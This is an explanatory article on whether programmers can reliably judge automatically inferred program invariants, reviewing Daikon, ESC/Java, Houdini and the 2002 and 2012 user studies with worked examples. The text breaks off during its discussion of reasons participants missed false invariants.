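# Can programmers reliably judge whether inferred invariants are correct?

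## What an inferred invariant is and what it means to judge one

An invariant is a statement that holds every time a program reaches a given point, for instance that an index never exceeds the length of the array it points into. Programmers use invariants as documentation, as checks that halt a program when something has gone wrong, and as goals for software that tries to prove programs correct. Most programs contain few invariants because writing them is tedious, so since the late 1990s researchers have built tools that propose them automatically. These tools usually analyze recordings of a program's runs, though more recent ones use a language model to generate invariants from the program's description. An inferred invariant is one proposed by a tool or model rather than written by a person. Some proposals are false, so someone has to decide which are true. Experiments since 2002 have produced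 conflicting results on whether programmers can do this reliably.

*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the idea with StackAr, a small Java class that implements a stack, a collection from which a program always removes the newest item first. StackAr keeps the items in a fixed-length array and the position of the newest item in a variable, `topOfStack`, which equals -1 when the stack is empty.

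A precondition is a statement that must hold when a function starts. The function that creates a new StackAr takes the desired capacity as input, and its precondition is that the capacity is at least 0, because it would fail with a negative number. A postcondition is a statement about a function's result and state that must hold when the function returns. For the same function, the postcondition is that the array is as long as the requested capacity and `topOfStack` is -1. A class invariant is a statement that must hold for every object of a class whenever one of the class's public functions starts or ends. In StackAr, one class invariant is that `topOfStack` lies between -1 and the last position in the array. Together, these statements form a specification, which describes precisely what a program must do. Users of Eiffel, a programming language with built-in support for specifications,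 call specifications contracts and their individual clauses assertions.

### How Daikon finds its candidates

Both of the early experiments on how people judge inferred invariants relied on Daikon, a tool that runs a program on tests and reports patterns that held in every run. The documentation of *CITADEL*, a program that connects Daikon to Eiffel, divides the process into steps that are much the same for any language:

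1. An instrumenter rewrites the program so that it records the values of its variables at chosen points, mainly where functions start and end.
2. The rewritten program runs through a test suite and leaves a file of recorded values.
3. Daikon takes a stock of templates, such as "_ is greater than 0" or "_ is an element of _", and fills the blanks with suitable variables in scope at each point.
4. It compares the resulting candidates with the recorded values and discards any candidate that a single record contradicts.
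5. It reports the survivors.

The 2007 version of Daikon had templates for 75 kinds of invariant. Their blanks could take a function's inputs, its result, the fields of an object, the values that variables had on entry, and 25 sorts of derived expression, such as the array element at a given index. Before printing anything, Daikon drops candidates that follow from others (if x always equals 5, it doesn't also report that x is at least 5). It also estimates the probability that a pattern would appear in random data, and keeps the pattern only if that probability is below a threshold that the user sets.

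An invented example shows how tests can fail to eliminate a false invariant. Suppose that a function, `largest`, takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the largest element. Its tests consist of several hundred lists of positive numbers, including [3, 7, 2] and [2, 8]. Daikon starts with several candidate invariants about the result: that it equals the first element, that it is odd, that it is greater than 0, that it is an element of the list, and that it is at least as large as every element. For [3, 7, 2] the function returns 7, which eliminates "equals the first element". For [2, 8] it returns 8, which eliminates "is odd". The other three candidates remain after all the tests. The last two hold for any correct version of the function. "The result is greater than 0" is false, since the largest element of [-4, -2] is -2, but it was not eliminated because no test contained such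 a list.

The filter for chance patterns does not help here, because several hundred positive results in a row would be very unlikely if the sign were random. Each further positive list makes the pattern look even less like chance. The pattern is real, but it is a property of the tests rather than the function.

Actual Daikon output contains the same mistake. For StackAr, Daikon reported that no item in the stack is ever null (Java's marker for "no object"), because the tests never put a null on the stack. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues, 2019) describes a function that adds a number to a counter. The project's tests called it only once per counter, so Daikon inferred that the counter is always 0 before the call. *EvoSpex* (2021), which presents a rival inference method, found that Daikon generally relied heavily on specific values it had observed, and produced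 assertions that held in the test suite but failed on a wider range of inputs.

### True of the code, or true to the intent

Calling an invariant correct can mean that it holds on every possible run of the code as written, or that it matches what the program should do. An invariant can meet one standard and not the other even when the code has no bug. For example, StackAr sets each array slot to null after removing an item, so the invariant that all slots above the top are null holds for this code. But another stack could leave the old items in place and serve its users equally well.

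With a bug the two readings come apart completely. Suppose the author of `largest` wrote it like this:

```
largest(items):
    best = 0
    for each x in items:
        if x > best: best = x
    return best
```

On positive numbers the function works. On [-4, -2] it returns 0, which is not in the list at all, because no element ever beats the starting value. Four statements about the result now fall out four ways:

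| Statement about the result | Holds of this code | Matches the intent |
|---|---|---|
| It is at least as large as every element | Yes | Yes |
| It is 0 or greater | Yes | No |
| It is an element of the list | No | Yes |
| It is greater than 0 | No | No |

Tests on positive lists contradict none of the four statements. If [-4, -2] is added to the tests, Daikon discards "an element of the list", the one statement that would have exposed the bug, and keeps "0 or greater". Wider testing makes Daikon's output match the code more closely, but in this case it also moves the output further from what the programmer intended. *Stateful Testing* (2011) avoids this problem by inferring contracts only from passing tests. This requires a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a program's output on a test is right.

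Bertrand Meyer, who designed Eiffel, thinks this problem defeats much of the purpose of inferring specifications. He argues in *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) that if a specification comes from the code, then the code is correct by definition, and contracts from inference alone would describe "the program as it is, bugs included". He would use inference for technical steps inside a proof, especially for statements about loops, and have programmers write the preconditions and postconditions themselves. Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that an inferred specification mixes the program's goal with details of the implementation and of the inputs it ran on, but argue that for some jobs, such as improving a test suite, this mixture is more useful than an ideal specification would be.

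These positions are closer than they look, because Meyer's objection is strongest where inference is the only source of the specification. If a person who knows what `largest` is for reads "0 or greater" and deletes it, the specification no longer comes from the code alone, but this requires the person to notice the mistake.

Preconditions make this ambiguity hard to avoid. From the positive lists, Daikon could also report that every element of the input is greater than 0. If that is a condition for using the function, then "the result is greater than 0" is correct after all. If the function should accept negative numbers, both statements are wrong. The code does not show which inputs the function should accept. *Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) left preconditions out of its experiment because a precondition expresses intended behaviour, and a tester has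 no way of knowing what the author intended.

Correctness against the code is easier to measure. In *Automatic generation of program specifications*, Nimmer and Ernst (2002) examined how much inferred specifications had to change before a static checker could verify them. A static checker tries to prove, without running the program, that stated properties hold. According to Ernst and colleagues, the checker could prove over 95% of what Daikon reported for the Java programs in that work. That figure is high, but a static checker would also confirm "0 or greater" for the faulty `largest`, because it checks properties against the code as written.

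### Too strong and too weak

A specification is too strong if it rules out some correct behaviour, and too weak if it permits some wrong behaviour. "The result is greater than 0" is too strong for `largest`, because it rules out the correct answer for [-4, -2], which is -2. "The result is at least as large as every element" is too weak, because a function that returned 1,000 for [3, 7, 2] would satisfy it. If the specification also requires the result to be an element of the list, only the correct answer satisfies it.

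An inferred clause can look reasonable and still be wrong for a single input. Hellendoorn and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the absolute value of a whole number. Its result is always at least 0, but if the tests never call it with 0, the tool may infer that the result is at least 1, which is wrong only for 0.

A reader can check whether a specification is too strong one clause at a time, because a single counterexample shows that a clause is too strong. Checking whether it is too weak means considering the specification as a whole, since every clause may be true while together they still permit absurd results. Marking each clause "correct" or "incorrect" therefore doesn't check whether anything is missing.

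### What mistakes cost, and how many candidates are wrong

Wrong acceptance means judging an incorrect invariant or specification to be correct, and wrong rejection means judging a correct one to be incorrect. Staats and colleagues describe the consequences of each error in software testing, where the accepted invariants serve as a test oracle. In regression testing, for example, a tester infers invariants from the old version of a program and checks whether the new version still satisfies them.

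Suppose a tester accepts "greater than 0" for a correct version of `largest`. When the next version correctly returns -2 for [-4, -2], the oracle raises a false alarm, and someone wastes time looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Now suppose the tester instead rejects "an element of the list", and a later change introduces the faulty starting value of 0. The function returns 0 for the same list, but the oracle raises no alarm because 0 satisfies the remaining clause, that the result is at least as large as every element. This mistake is harder to notice than a false alarm. Accepting "0 or greater" from a version that already has the bug is worse than either mistake, because the oracle misses the bug while it exists and raises a false alarm once someone fixes it.

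Staats and colleagues argue that a person has to judge inferred invariants because no tool can extract what a program should do from what it does, and because most inference tools see only a finite number of runs. More tests or a static checker can reduce the second problem, but no procedure can decide the truth of every statement about every program, so practical tools offer weaker guarantees. For example, *Synthesizing Contracts Correct Modulo a Test Generator* (Astorga, Saha and colleagues, 2021) aims, as its title indicates, for contracts that are correct relative to a program that generates tests. No amount of computation on the code can solve the first problem, because the missing information is outside the code, in the documentation or in somebody's head.

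The amount of sorting depends on how often the candidates are wrong. Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, ran Daikon on 25 Eiffel classes, some from widely used libraries and some by students, and compared more than 19,500 inferred clauses with the contracts already in the code. About a third of the inferred clauses were incorrect or irrelevant. Daikon produced around five times as many relevant clauses as the programmers had written, but found only about 60% of the programmers' own, so an inferred specification may well be too weak even if programmers sort its clauses perfectly.

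Less than half of that third is probably due to false invariants. Staats and colleagues, citing the same study, report that 0 to 60% of assertions were incorrect with large test suites, with an average of 10%. Hellendoorn and colleagues cite its results for a medium-sized suite, where 83 to 92% of the preconditions and postconditions were valid but only 54 to 67% were relevant. They also suspect that the choice of classes made the tool's results look better, since these were isolated pieces of library code of at most 1,500 lines. When they labelled Daikon's output on larger projects by hand, less than a third was valid.

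The 19,500 clauses come to nearly 800 per class. Even at the lower error rate of one in ten, a reviewer of a single class has to find close to 80 false clauses among some 700 true ones. A reviewer who accepted every clause unread would classify 90% of them correctly without catching a single error, so an overall score is a poor measure of skill unless the experimenter counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

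## 2002: programmers with a checker find wrong invariants easy to discard

In the earliest of these experiments, Jeremy Nimmer and Michael Ernst, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave programmers Daikon's output for small Java classes, including some sets in which most of the invariants were wrong. *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* reports no sign that the wrong invariants slowed participants down or left more errors in their final answers, and concludes that users "effortlessly discard poor suggestions". But every participant also had a static checker, ESC/Java, which flagged the statements it could not prove. How far the result reflects the programmers' own judgement depends on how much of the sorting the checker did.

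### How ESC/Java exposes a false invariant

ESC/Java looks for mistakes that would stop a running Java program, such as reading past the end of an array or using null where the program needs an object. Programmers help it by adding annotations (preconditions, postconditions and class invariants) in specially marked comments. Flanagan, Leino and colleagues (2002) explain in *Extended Static Checking for Java* that the tool checks one function at a time. It assumes that the function's preconditions hold at the start and that any function called from it meets its specification. It then translates the function into a logical formula and passes this to a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. If the prover finds no proof, ESC/Java prints a warning with the line of code and any annotation concerned.

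ESC/Java has to prove each annotation in some places and can assume it in others. In StackAr, the invariant that `topOfStack` never exceeds the array's last index helps ESC/Java prove that reading the top item is safe. ESC/Java also has to prove that adding and removing items never breaks the invariant.

Nimmer's master's thesis, *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* (2002), gives an example of a false invariant. The tests for a stack class put objects of several types on the stack but removed only strings. Daikon therefore inferred that the function for removing an item always returns a string. ESC/Java warned that this postcondition might not hold, since nothing in the code prevents the top item from being something else. The programmer could then delete the postcondition, or add a test that removed another type of object and run Daikon again.

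ESC/Java may warn about a true annotation because another annotation is missing or because the proof is too hard for its prover. It can also miss a false annotation, because by default it checks only about one and a half iterations of a loop and ignores the possibility that a number grows too large for the computer to store. Flanagan and colleagues accepted both kinds of error on purpose, arguing that a checker is worth using if it finds enough mistakes to justify the effort.

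### Houdini, which discards candidates without a person

Nimmer and Ernst also tested a second source of invariants, Houdini. Flanagan and Leino (2000), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, designed it for programs that have no annotations at all. It works as follows:

1. Houdini fills the program with candidate annotations from a few templates. For example, it compares each whole-number field of a class with other fields and with constants such as -1, 0 and 1, using all six of the operators <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >.
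2. ESC/Java checks the program with all the candidates in place.
3. Houdini deletes every candidate that ESC/Java could not prove.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until ESC/Java has no more objections to the candidates, because deleting one candidate can remove the support for another.

The candidates include contradictions, such as "less than 0" and "at least 0" for the same field, but these do no harm because ESC/Java will fail to prove at least one of the two. This leaves the largest set of candidates that ESC/Java can prove together, without anyone having to judge them.

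In the experiment, Houdini ran in the background and participants never saw its annotations. Daikon's output appeared in the source code, and participants had to decide what to keep. Nimmer and Ernst could not obtain Houdini, so they wrote their own version from the published descriptions.

### The experiment

Of the 47 people who took part, Nimmer and Ernst disqualified five for not following the instructions and one for declining to finish. Most of the remaining 41 were graduate students in computer science at MIT or the University of Washington. They had been programming for almost 12 years on average, but none had used ESC/Java, Houdini or Daikon before. (Some accounts give 33 participants, among them an abstract of the paper on the listing site Sciweavers and Staats and colleagues. That abstract mentions only poor test suites, whereas the published experiment also used good ones, so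 it probably describes an earlier stage of the study.)

Each participant worked on two of three classes from a data structures textbook. DisjSets tracks which items belong to the same group, StackAr is the stack described earlier, and QueueAr is a queue, which always removes its oldest item first. Each class has 28 to 55 lines of code, not counting comments and blank lines. The task was to edit the annotations until ESC/Java gave no warnings about either the class or a second piece of code that used it. This would mean that ESC/Java had found no way for either to stop with a runtime error. Participants could not change the code and had an hour for each class.

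For each class, a participant received no help, Houdini, or Daikon output from a tiny, small or good test suite. The tiny suites were little more than examples of how to call the class. The small suites took three to five minutes to write, and the good ones about half an hour. The written instructions, which Nimmer reproduces, warned participants that some of the supplied annotations might not always be true.

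The supplied invariants varied widely in quality. Nimmer and Ernst measured quality by precision, the share of statements in a set that are correct. They counted a statement as correct if it belonged to the nearest set that ESC/Java could verify in full. The last column below can be calculated from the two before it, with some rounding.

| Class | Test suite | Function calls in the tests | Invariants supplied | Precision | Invariants to remove |
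|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisjSets | Tiny | 389 | 20 | 0.65 | 7 |
| DisjSets | Small | 1,219 | 28 | 0.71 | 8 |
| DisjSets | Good | 11,809 | 31 | 0.94 | 2 |
| StackAr | Tiny | 32 | 26 | 0.54 | 12 |
| StackAr | Small | 141 | 29 | 0.83 | 5 |
| StackAr | Good | 2,783 | 36 | 1.00 | 0 |
| QueueAr | Tiny | 32 | 46 | 0.37 | 29 |
| QueueAr | Small | 490 | 51 | 0.47 | 27 |
| QueueAr | Good | 7,652 | 53 | 0.74 | 14 |

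Besides removing the wrong invariants, programmers had to add those that ESC/Java needed but Daikon had missed. With the tiny test suite for QueueAr, Daikon supplied fewer than half of the invariants ESC/Java needed.

### Success, time and remaining errors

No participant finished QueueAr, a queue stored in an array that wraps around, so the queue can start near the end of the array and continue at the beginning. ESC/Java needed a complicated invariant describing which positions were in use, and neither Daikon nor Houdini produced it. Nimmer and Ernst report that participants spent a significant amount of time looking for it.

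On the other two classes, participants succeeded 36% of the time without help and 71% of the time with either tool. By treatment, the rates were 83% with Houdini and 54%, 67% and 100% with Daikon output from the tiny, small and good suites. The Daikon figures suggest that worse suggestions may have reduced success. The differences between the tools were not statistically significant, but the groups were small. The 41 participants made 82 attempts, and if these were evenly spread, each treatment had only about 11 attempts on the two easier classes. An experiment this small could easily miss a real difference between 54% and 100%.

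The perfect score with good test suites is also weak evidence that programmers can discard wrong suggestions, because these participants received no wrong invariants for StackAr and only about two for DisjSets.

The kind of help made no statistically significant difference to the time taken, although participants with Daikon output from good suites averaged 45 minutes and those without help 53. The comparison is less sensitive because Nimmer and Ernst recorded the 60-minute limit for everyone who failed, including those who gave up early. If wrong suggestions delayed someone who would have failed anyway, the delay would not appear in the data.

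The experiment's closest measure of whether people removed incorrect invariants was precision at the end of the hour. It averaged 98% for DisjSets and StackAr and 88% for QueueAr, and did not differ significantly between treatments. Everyone who succeeded scored 100% by definition, because ESC/Java had verified all their annotations, which raises the 98% average. QueueAr is more informative because nobody succeeded on it. Someone who started with the tiny suite's 46 invariants and added none would have had to delete about 27 of the 29 incorrect ones to reach 88%. Participants given poor Daikon output must therefore have removed most of the errors, unless they scored well below the average and the experiment was too small to detect the difference.

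They also kept many correct invariants that the task didn't require. For example, many Daikon users specified that the unused positions in a stack's array are null. Nimmer and Ernst took the working answer nearest to each participant's and divided its number of provable statements by the smallest number that would have satisfied ESC/Java. This ratio was 1.75 with Daikon output from good test suites, 1.47 with output from poorer ones, and 1.25 with Houdini or no help. The extra statements make a specification less likely to be too weak, but participants who left them in did not necessarily examine them, because ESC/Java gave no warnings about them.

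### What participants reported

In interviews after the experiment, most participants who had received Daikon's invariants said removing wrong ones was easy. Others said many were easy to remove but some complex ones took a while to assess. About half of the Daikon users called the annotations certainly helpful. They learned the notation and got an idea of what sort of statement to look for, even from inaccurate annotations. The main complaint was the amount of text, which frustrated about a third of those with output from tiny or small suites and overwhelmed some of them. Nobody with output from a good suite reported this problem.

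In the interviews, participants said that ESC/Java's warnings quickly pointed to postconditions that did not hold, which made it likely that the annotation was at fault. Every participant with Daikon output worked from one warning to the next, although participants generally found this less efficient than studying the class first and then writing all the annotations that seemed relevant. Nimmer and Ernst concluded that a wrong annotation is relatively easy to judge when a person sees a warning about it and understands what it means. They considered a true annotation that ESC/Java can't verify to be harder, because the person has to work out what is missing.

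Houdini spared people this work but was less popular. Of its 14 users, three had a positive opinion, five were neutral and six were negative. They found it slow and had trouble working out what it was doing. About a quarter of what they wrote was unnecessary because Houdini would have inferred it. The original Houdini's interface displayed the rejected candidates and linked each one to the warning that ruled it out. Flanagan and Leino considered this the most important part of the interface, but the version in the experiment lacked it. Lahiri and Vanegue (2010) argue in *ExplainHoudini* that users need to understand why Houdini removed an annotation before they can improve the set.

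### The false property in the textbook

Wrong invariants were easy to remove except in DisjSets. This class numbers its items from 0 and arranges each group as a tree. The array entry `s[i]` holds the number of item i's parent, or -1 if item i is a root. To merge two groups, the class makes one root the parent of the other.

In the tiny and small test suites, every parent happened to have a lower number than its child, and Daikon inferred invariants that depended on this pattern. The pattern does not always hold, because merging items 5 and 4 in that order makes item 5 the parent of item 4.

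Participants also had an extract from the textbook, which illustrated the class with three merges: 4 with 5, 6 with 7, and 4 with 6. The diagrams showed 4 as the parent of 5 and 6, and 6 as the parent of 7, so every parent again had the lower number. Some participants believed this was a rule and spent time trying to get ESC/Java to verify invariants based on it.

These participants had the code, which was only a few lines long, and a checker that could not prove the statements. They took its warnings to mean that a true invariant needed more support, which is sometimes correct. The textbook seemed to confirm Daikon's suggestion because its examples left out the same cases as the tests. Documentation often explains a program with a few simple cases, so a reader who checks an inferred invariant against it may find that the invariant holds there by the same coincidence.

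ESC/Java limited the harm from false invariants because participants could not finish until it stopped issuing warnings about them. Without the checker, participants who believed the pattern would have had no reason to keep looking. Nimmer and Ernst suggest that someone with a broader task would want to improve the tests, but that person would also have to notice that the pattern is accidental.

### How much of the judging was human

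A participant could have achieved high precision without judging any invariant, by repeatedly running ESC/Java and deleting every supplied annotation it could not prove. This is Houdini's procedure, done by hand with Daikon's candidates. Participants probably did more, because those who succeeded often had to add missing annotations, which required some understanding of the class. But we can't tell from the final scores whether a participant saw why an invariant was false or deleted it because of a warning. Nimmer and Ernst suggest that the warnings may explain the high precision. The summary of Nimmer's thesis more carefully states that wrong suggestions are no hindrance "when evaluated with the help of a static checker".

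The experiment did not measure how well people classify invariants unaided. No group judged Daikon's output without ESC/Java. The researchers analyzed only the final annotations, not participants' first opinion of each one, so they could not count wrong acceptances that a warning later corrected. Wrong rejections could also go unnoticed, because deleting a true invariant that ESC/Java didn't need had no effect on precision or on whether the participant succeeded.

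The standard of correctness was also narrow, because participants only had to show that the code would not stop with a runtime error. A function such as the faulty `largest` can run without such an error and still return wrong answers.

A precondition could pass this test and still be wrong. ESC/Java assumes a precondition when it checks the function itself, and tests it only where other code calls that function. Suppose Daikon had proposed that the capacity of a new StackAr must be at least 1. If the code that used the class never created a stack with capacity 0, ESC/Java would have given no warning, even though StackAr can handle that case. Keeping this precondition would not have lowered a participant's precision, but the specification would have been too strong.

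Nimmer and Ernst also acknowledge that their participants were new to the tools and that the classes were small enough for a session of about three hours. They expected the results to extend to larger programs, because both Daikon and ESC/Java work on one class at a time and most invariants that ESC/Java needs are simple. In two larger programs, ESC/Java needed about one annotation for every seven lines of code, compared with one for every 1.7 lines in QueueAr. Their argument is reasonable for the effort of satisfying ESC/Java, but weaker for judging whether a specification matches what a large program is meant to do, which may require knowledge of many classes at once.

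The experiment supports the claim that people with a checker can start from poor suggestions and still end up with few statements that the checker can't prove, so automatic checks remain a useful aid. But Nimmer and Ernst drew the broader lesson that tools which propose invariants "need not be perfect" and that even very small test suites are useful. If people discard errors easily, a tool can propose many candidates and leave the sorting to its users. Staats and colleagues objected that the study had not rigorously measured how well users classify invariants and that a static checker is not always available. In their 2012 study, participants worked without a checker and made frequent mistakes.

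## 2012: thirty students classify invariants without a checker

Staats and colleagues measured how well people judge inferred invariants without a checker to warn them about the false ones. They gave 30 students at two South Korean universities a printed Java class with Daikon's output written into it and asked them to mark each invariant correct or incorrect. On average, the students misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the university and the Java class.

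### The participants and their task

The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with 11 graduate students in an advanced software engineering course at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), and then with 20 undergraduates in an optional seminar at Kyungpook National University (KNU). Nineteen of the undergraduates finished.

Each participant received one of three Java classes at random. StackAr is the stack from the earlier examples. Matrix, from the linear algebra library JAMA, represents a rectangular table of numbers. PolyFunction, from the library Math4J, represents polynomials such as 3x² + 2. In trial runs, Matrix and PolyFunction were too long for the time available, so the researchers removed functions that nearly duplicated others and functions that required a strong grasp of linear algebra or calculus. They shortened both classes again for KNU, where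 the study had one 90-minute session instead of two.

They produced the invariants by running Daikon on 1,000 tests per class. Randoop generated the tests by stringing together random calls to a class's functions and using the results to guide further calls. They chose 1,000 tests because most of the invariants were then correct, but errors were still fairly common. In the table below, the numbers of incorrect invariants are calculated from the percentages they report, and the last column is the time allowed divided by the number of invariants.

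| Study | Class | Participants | Statements of code | Invariants | Incorrect invariants | Seconds per invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | StackAr | 3 | 35 | 85 | 30 | 42 |
| KAIST | Matrix | 4 | 135 | 127 | 23 | 28 |
| KAIST | PolyFunction | 4 | 150 | 124 | 26 | 29 |
| KNU | StackAr | 7 | 35 | 85 | 30 | 25 |
| KNU | Matrix | 6 | 122 | 88 | 18 | 24 |
| KNU | PolyFunction | 6 | 110 | 84 | 14 | 25 |

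The lists contained postconditions and class invariants but no preconditions. The researchers considered keeping the preconditions and telling participants to assume they were true, but several were plainly false, and in trial runs these made the postconditions hard to understand.

Each session began with a presentation on invariants, which lasted 90 minutes at KAIST and 30 at KNU and included examples of correct and incorrect ones. Participants then received their class without annotations and had 20 to 25 minutes to write five invariants, so that they would study the code before seeing Daikon's suggestions. They then received the annotated version and had 60 minutes (KAIST) or 35 minutes (KNU) to mark the invariants. They could leave one blank if they were unsure or ran out of time.

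The invariants were written in the Java Modeling Language, a specification notation that looks much like Java. Some used Daikon's helper functions, and participants had a printed list of these. Everyone worked on paper because KNU did not have enough computers and the researchers wanted the two studies to be comparable.

The presentation explained that the invariants were for regression testing, so participants could assume the program was correct. An invariant was correct if it held on every possible run of the code as written, whatever the programmer intended.

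### How the researchers decided which invariants were correct

Staats and colleagues had hoped to build their answer key with a static checker. They tried about ten tools, and every one of them was almost undocumented, failed to run, or could not handle the language features in the code and the invariants. Since they could not prove the invariants, they tried to disprove them:

1. They compiled each class with a special compiler that turns the invariants into checks, so that any run that violates one produces an error.
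2. They ran 100,000 Randoop tests on each class, a hundred times as many as Daikon had seen.
3. Because Randoop missed some kinds of input, they wrote another random test generator by hand for each class and ran it for 24 hours.
4. Three of the authors examined every invariant that was still standing. They tried to construct an input that would violate it or, failing that, to understand why it was correct.

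The researchers counted any invariant that survived all this as correct. Their answer key is therefore more reliable for incorrect invariants than for correct ones. They had a run that violated each incorrect invariant, but an invariant counted as correct could still be false in a case nobody had thought of. Participants who rejected such an invariant would have lost a mark, and those who accepted it would have gained one. Mistakes in the key would tend to inflate the recorded number of wrong rejections and reduce the recorded number of wrong acceptances.

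The researchers argue that a few such mistakes would not change their conclusions, because participants' scores varied widely. This seems right. The key would have to be wrong about a large share of the invariants that three people had studied without a time limit to account for a wrong rejection rate of around 30%.

### How often participants were right

The next table gives the percentage of invariants that participants classified correctly. The lowest, median and highest values in each group are individual participants' scores, and the standard deviation, in percentage points, measures the spread of the scores.

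| Study and class | Invariants | Lowest | Mean | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, StackAr | Correct | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 1.48 |
| KAIST, StackAr | Incorrect | 30.0% | 55.5% | 40.0% | 96.6% | 29.3 |
| KAIST, Matrix | Correct | 48.0% | 75.9% | 89.4% | 96.1% | 18.7 |
| KAIST, Matrix | Incorrect | 60.8% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 91.3% | 11.0 |
| KAIST, PolyFunction | Correct | 63.2% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 79.5% | 6.16 |
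| KAIST, PolyFunction | Incorrect | 23.0% | 46.1% | 53.8% | 57.6% | 13.5 |
| KNU, StackAr | Correct | 45.4% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 96.3% | 17.0 |
| KNU, StackAr | Incorrect | 20.0% | 41.4% | 36.6% | 83.3% | 18.2 |
| KNU, Matrix | Correct | 40.0% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 95.7% | 17.3 |
| KNU, Matrix | Incorrect | 50.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 6.74 |
| KNU, PolyFunction | Correct | 31.4% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 94.2% | 20.5 |
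| KNU, PolyFunction | Incorrect | 7.14% | 54.7% | 78.5% | 85.7% | 34.4 |

Subtracting the means from 100% gives the error rates quoted above. (The paper's introduction once puts the highest error rate for correct invariants at 39.8%, and its results section once gives a lowest mean of 41.6% for incorrect invariants at KAIST. The table supports 31.7% and 46.1%.)

These error rates are best read as upper limits because they seem to include invariants that participants left blank. Staats and colleagues say they used only firm answers in their statistics. But every individual score in the table matches a whole number of invariants out of the full set. For example, 7.14% is 1 out of 14, and 96.6% is 29 out of 30. If they had left out the blanks, the totals would have differed between participants. The effect is probably modest, since the median share of blanks ranged from 0 to 13.7%.

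In all six groups, participants accepted correct invariants more often than incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The difference was sometimes small. For example, the KNU students who worked on StackAr accepted about three quarters of its correct invariants and up to 59% of its incorrect ones.

A participant who marked every invariant "correct" would have scored 65% on StackAr and between 79 and 83% on the other two classes. Only the KAIST StackAr group did better than this, averaging 78% over all its invariants. The other five groups averaged between 63 and 76%. They caught many false invariants but rejected an even larger number of true ones.

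Staats and colleagues predicted that people would be better at judging correct invariants than incorrect ones. They tested this by comparing each participant's scores on the two kinds. If both were equally easy to judge, swapping a participant's two scores would make no systematic difference, so the researchers calculated how often such swaps would produce a gap as large as the observed one. The probability was 0.038 for KAIST and 0.004 for KNU, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. The size of the gap varied, and in the KAIST Matrix group the two means were only two points apart.

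The prediction assumed that a person reading an invariant tries to think of a counterexample, rejects the invariant if one comes to mind, and otherwise accepts it. Wrong acceptances would then be common, because counterexamples are hard to find, but wrong rejections would be rare, because they require a counterexample that doesn't work.

Participants often rejected correct invariants, which surprised the researchers. In five of the six groups, participants failed to accept between 24 and 32% of the correct invariants. Affirmation bias, a tendency to answer "correct" whether or not the statement is correct, is therefore unlikely to explain the results by itself, because strongly biased participants would have rejected few invariants, correct or incorrect. The paper does not report why people gave particular answers, so it is unclear whether they imagined runs that could not happen, misread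 the notation, or distrusted statements they did not understand.

The averages also hide large differences between students. Only three students at KAIST worked on StackAr, so the table shows all of their scores. They recognized 49, 50 and 51 of the 55 correct invariants, but one student caught 29 of the 30 incorrect ones and the others caught 12 and 9. At KNU, one of the six students who worked on PolyFunction caught only one of the 14 incorrect invariants, while at least three caught 11 or more.

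### The search for an explanation

The three classes in the 2002 experiment were all small data structures, and Staats and colleagues expected people to do worse on longer and more complicated code. Functions in Matrix and PolyFunction are about three times as complicated as those in StackAr, measured by cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function.

The three KNU groups did not differ significantly in any of six pairwise comparisons, three on correct invariants and three on incorrect ones. The p-values ranged from 0.06 to 0.98. The lowest came from comparing StackAr with Matrix on incorrect invariants, where the difference was in the opposite direction from the prediction. Students caught 41% of the false invariants in the small class and 60% in the large one. The KAIST groups were too small to compare.

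This is weak evidence that program size doesn't matter. The researchers defend the number of participants by noting that twelve people can be split into two groups of six in 924 ways, which is enough for a test to reach significance. That shows only that a significant result was possible. With six or seven people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 points. The largest class also had only 150 statements, so the comparison reveals little about programs with thousands.

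Next they checked whether any features of the invariants or the participants were related to success. For each invariant, they counted the operators, variables and helper functions, and recorded which operators it contained. For each participant, they used grades, years of programming experience and confidence in understanding invariants. None of these features had a correlation above 0.3 with success, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and no correlation was consistent across the two studies. Combinations of features did not predict success either.

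An employer therefore could not have used any of these measures to pick reliable judges from among these students. The results don't rule out that experience matters, because correlations in small samples are imprecise. A correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant with 19 people, and about 0.6 with 11.

The invariants varied continuously in difficulty. The researchers had also expected most of them to be either obvious to nearly everyone or misjudged by nearly everyone, in which case a tool could stop producing the kind people misjudged. In some groups everyone judged more than half of the invariants correctly, but for most classes, most invariants were misjudged by 20 to 80% of participants. No group had more than six invariants that everyone misjudged.

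Participants who judged the hard invariants correctly tended to score higher overall. For each invariant, Staats and colleagues averaged the overall scores of the participants who had judged it correctly. This average usually rose with the share of participants who had misjudged the invariant. In 10 of 12 cases the correlation was statistically significant, with values from 0.32 to 1.0. The researchers concluded that some property of the invariants themselves must make them difficult, and that later research might discover it.

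That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the same pattern can appear when all invariants are equally hard. Suppose that Anna judges 90% of invariants correctly and Ben 50%, and that which ones they miss is random. When both are right about an invariant, the average overall score of the people who got it right is 70%. When only one is right, it is Anna nine times out of ten, so the average rises to 86%. People who correctly judge an invariant that others missed therefore tend to have higher overall scores, even though no invariant is harder than the rest. The invariants that almost everybody missed are better evidence that some are difficult in themselves, because the researchers found specific reasons why people missed them.

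### Three ways to miss a false invariant

Each author separately went through the incorrect invariants, looking mainly for those that more than 80% of participants had accepted. Three patterns emerged.

#### A return value with two meanings

Some functions return a special value to signal that something has gone wrong, but can also return that value in normal use. StackAr's `top` function, which returns the newest item without removing it, is an example:

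```
top():
    if the stack is empty: return null
    return theArray[topOfStack]
```

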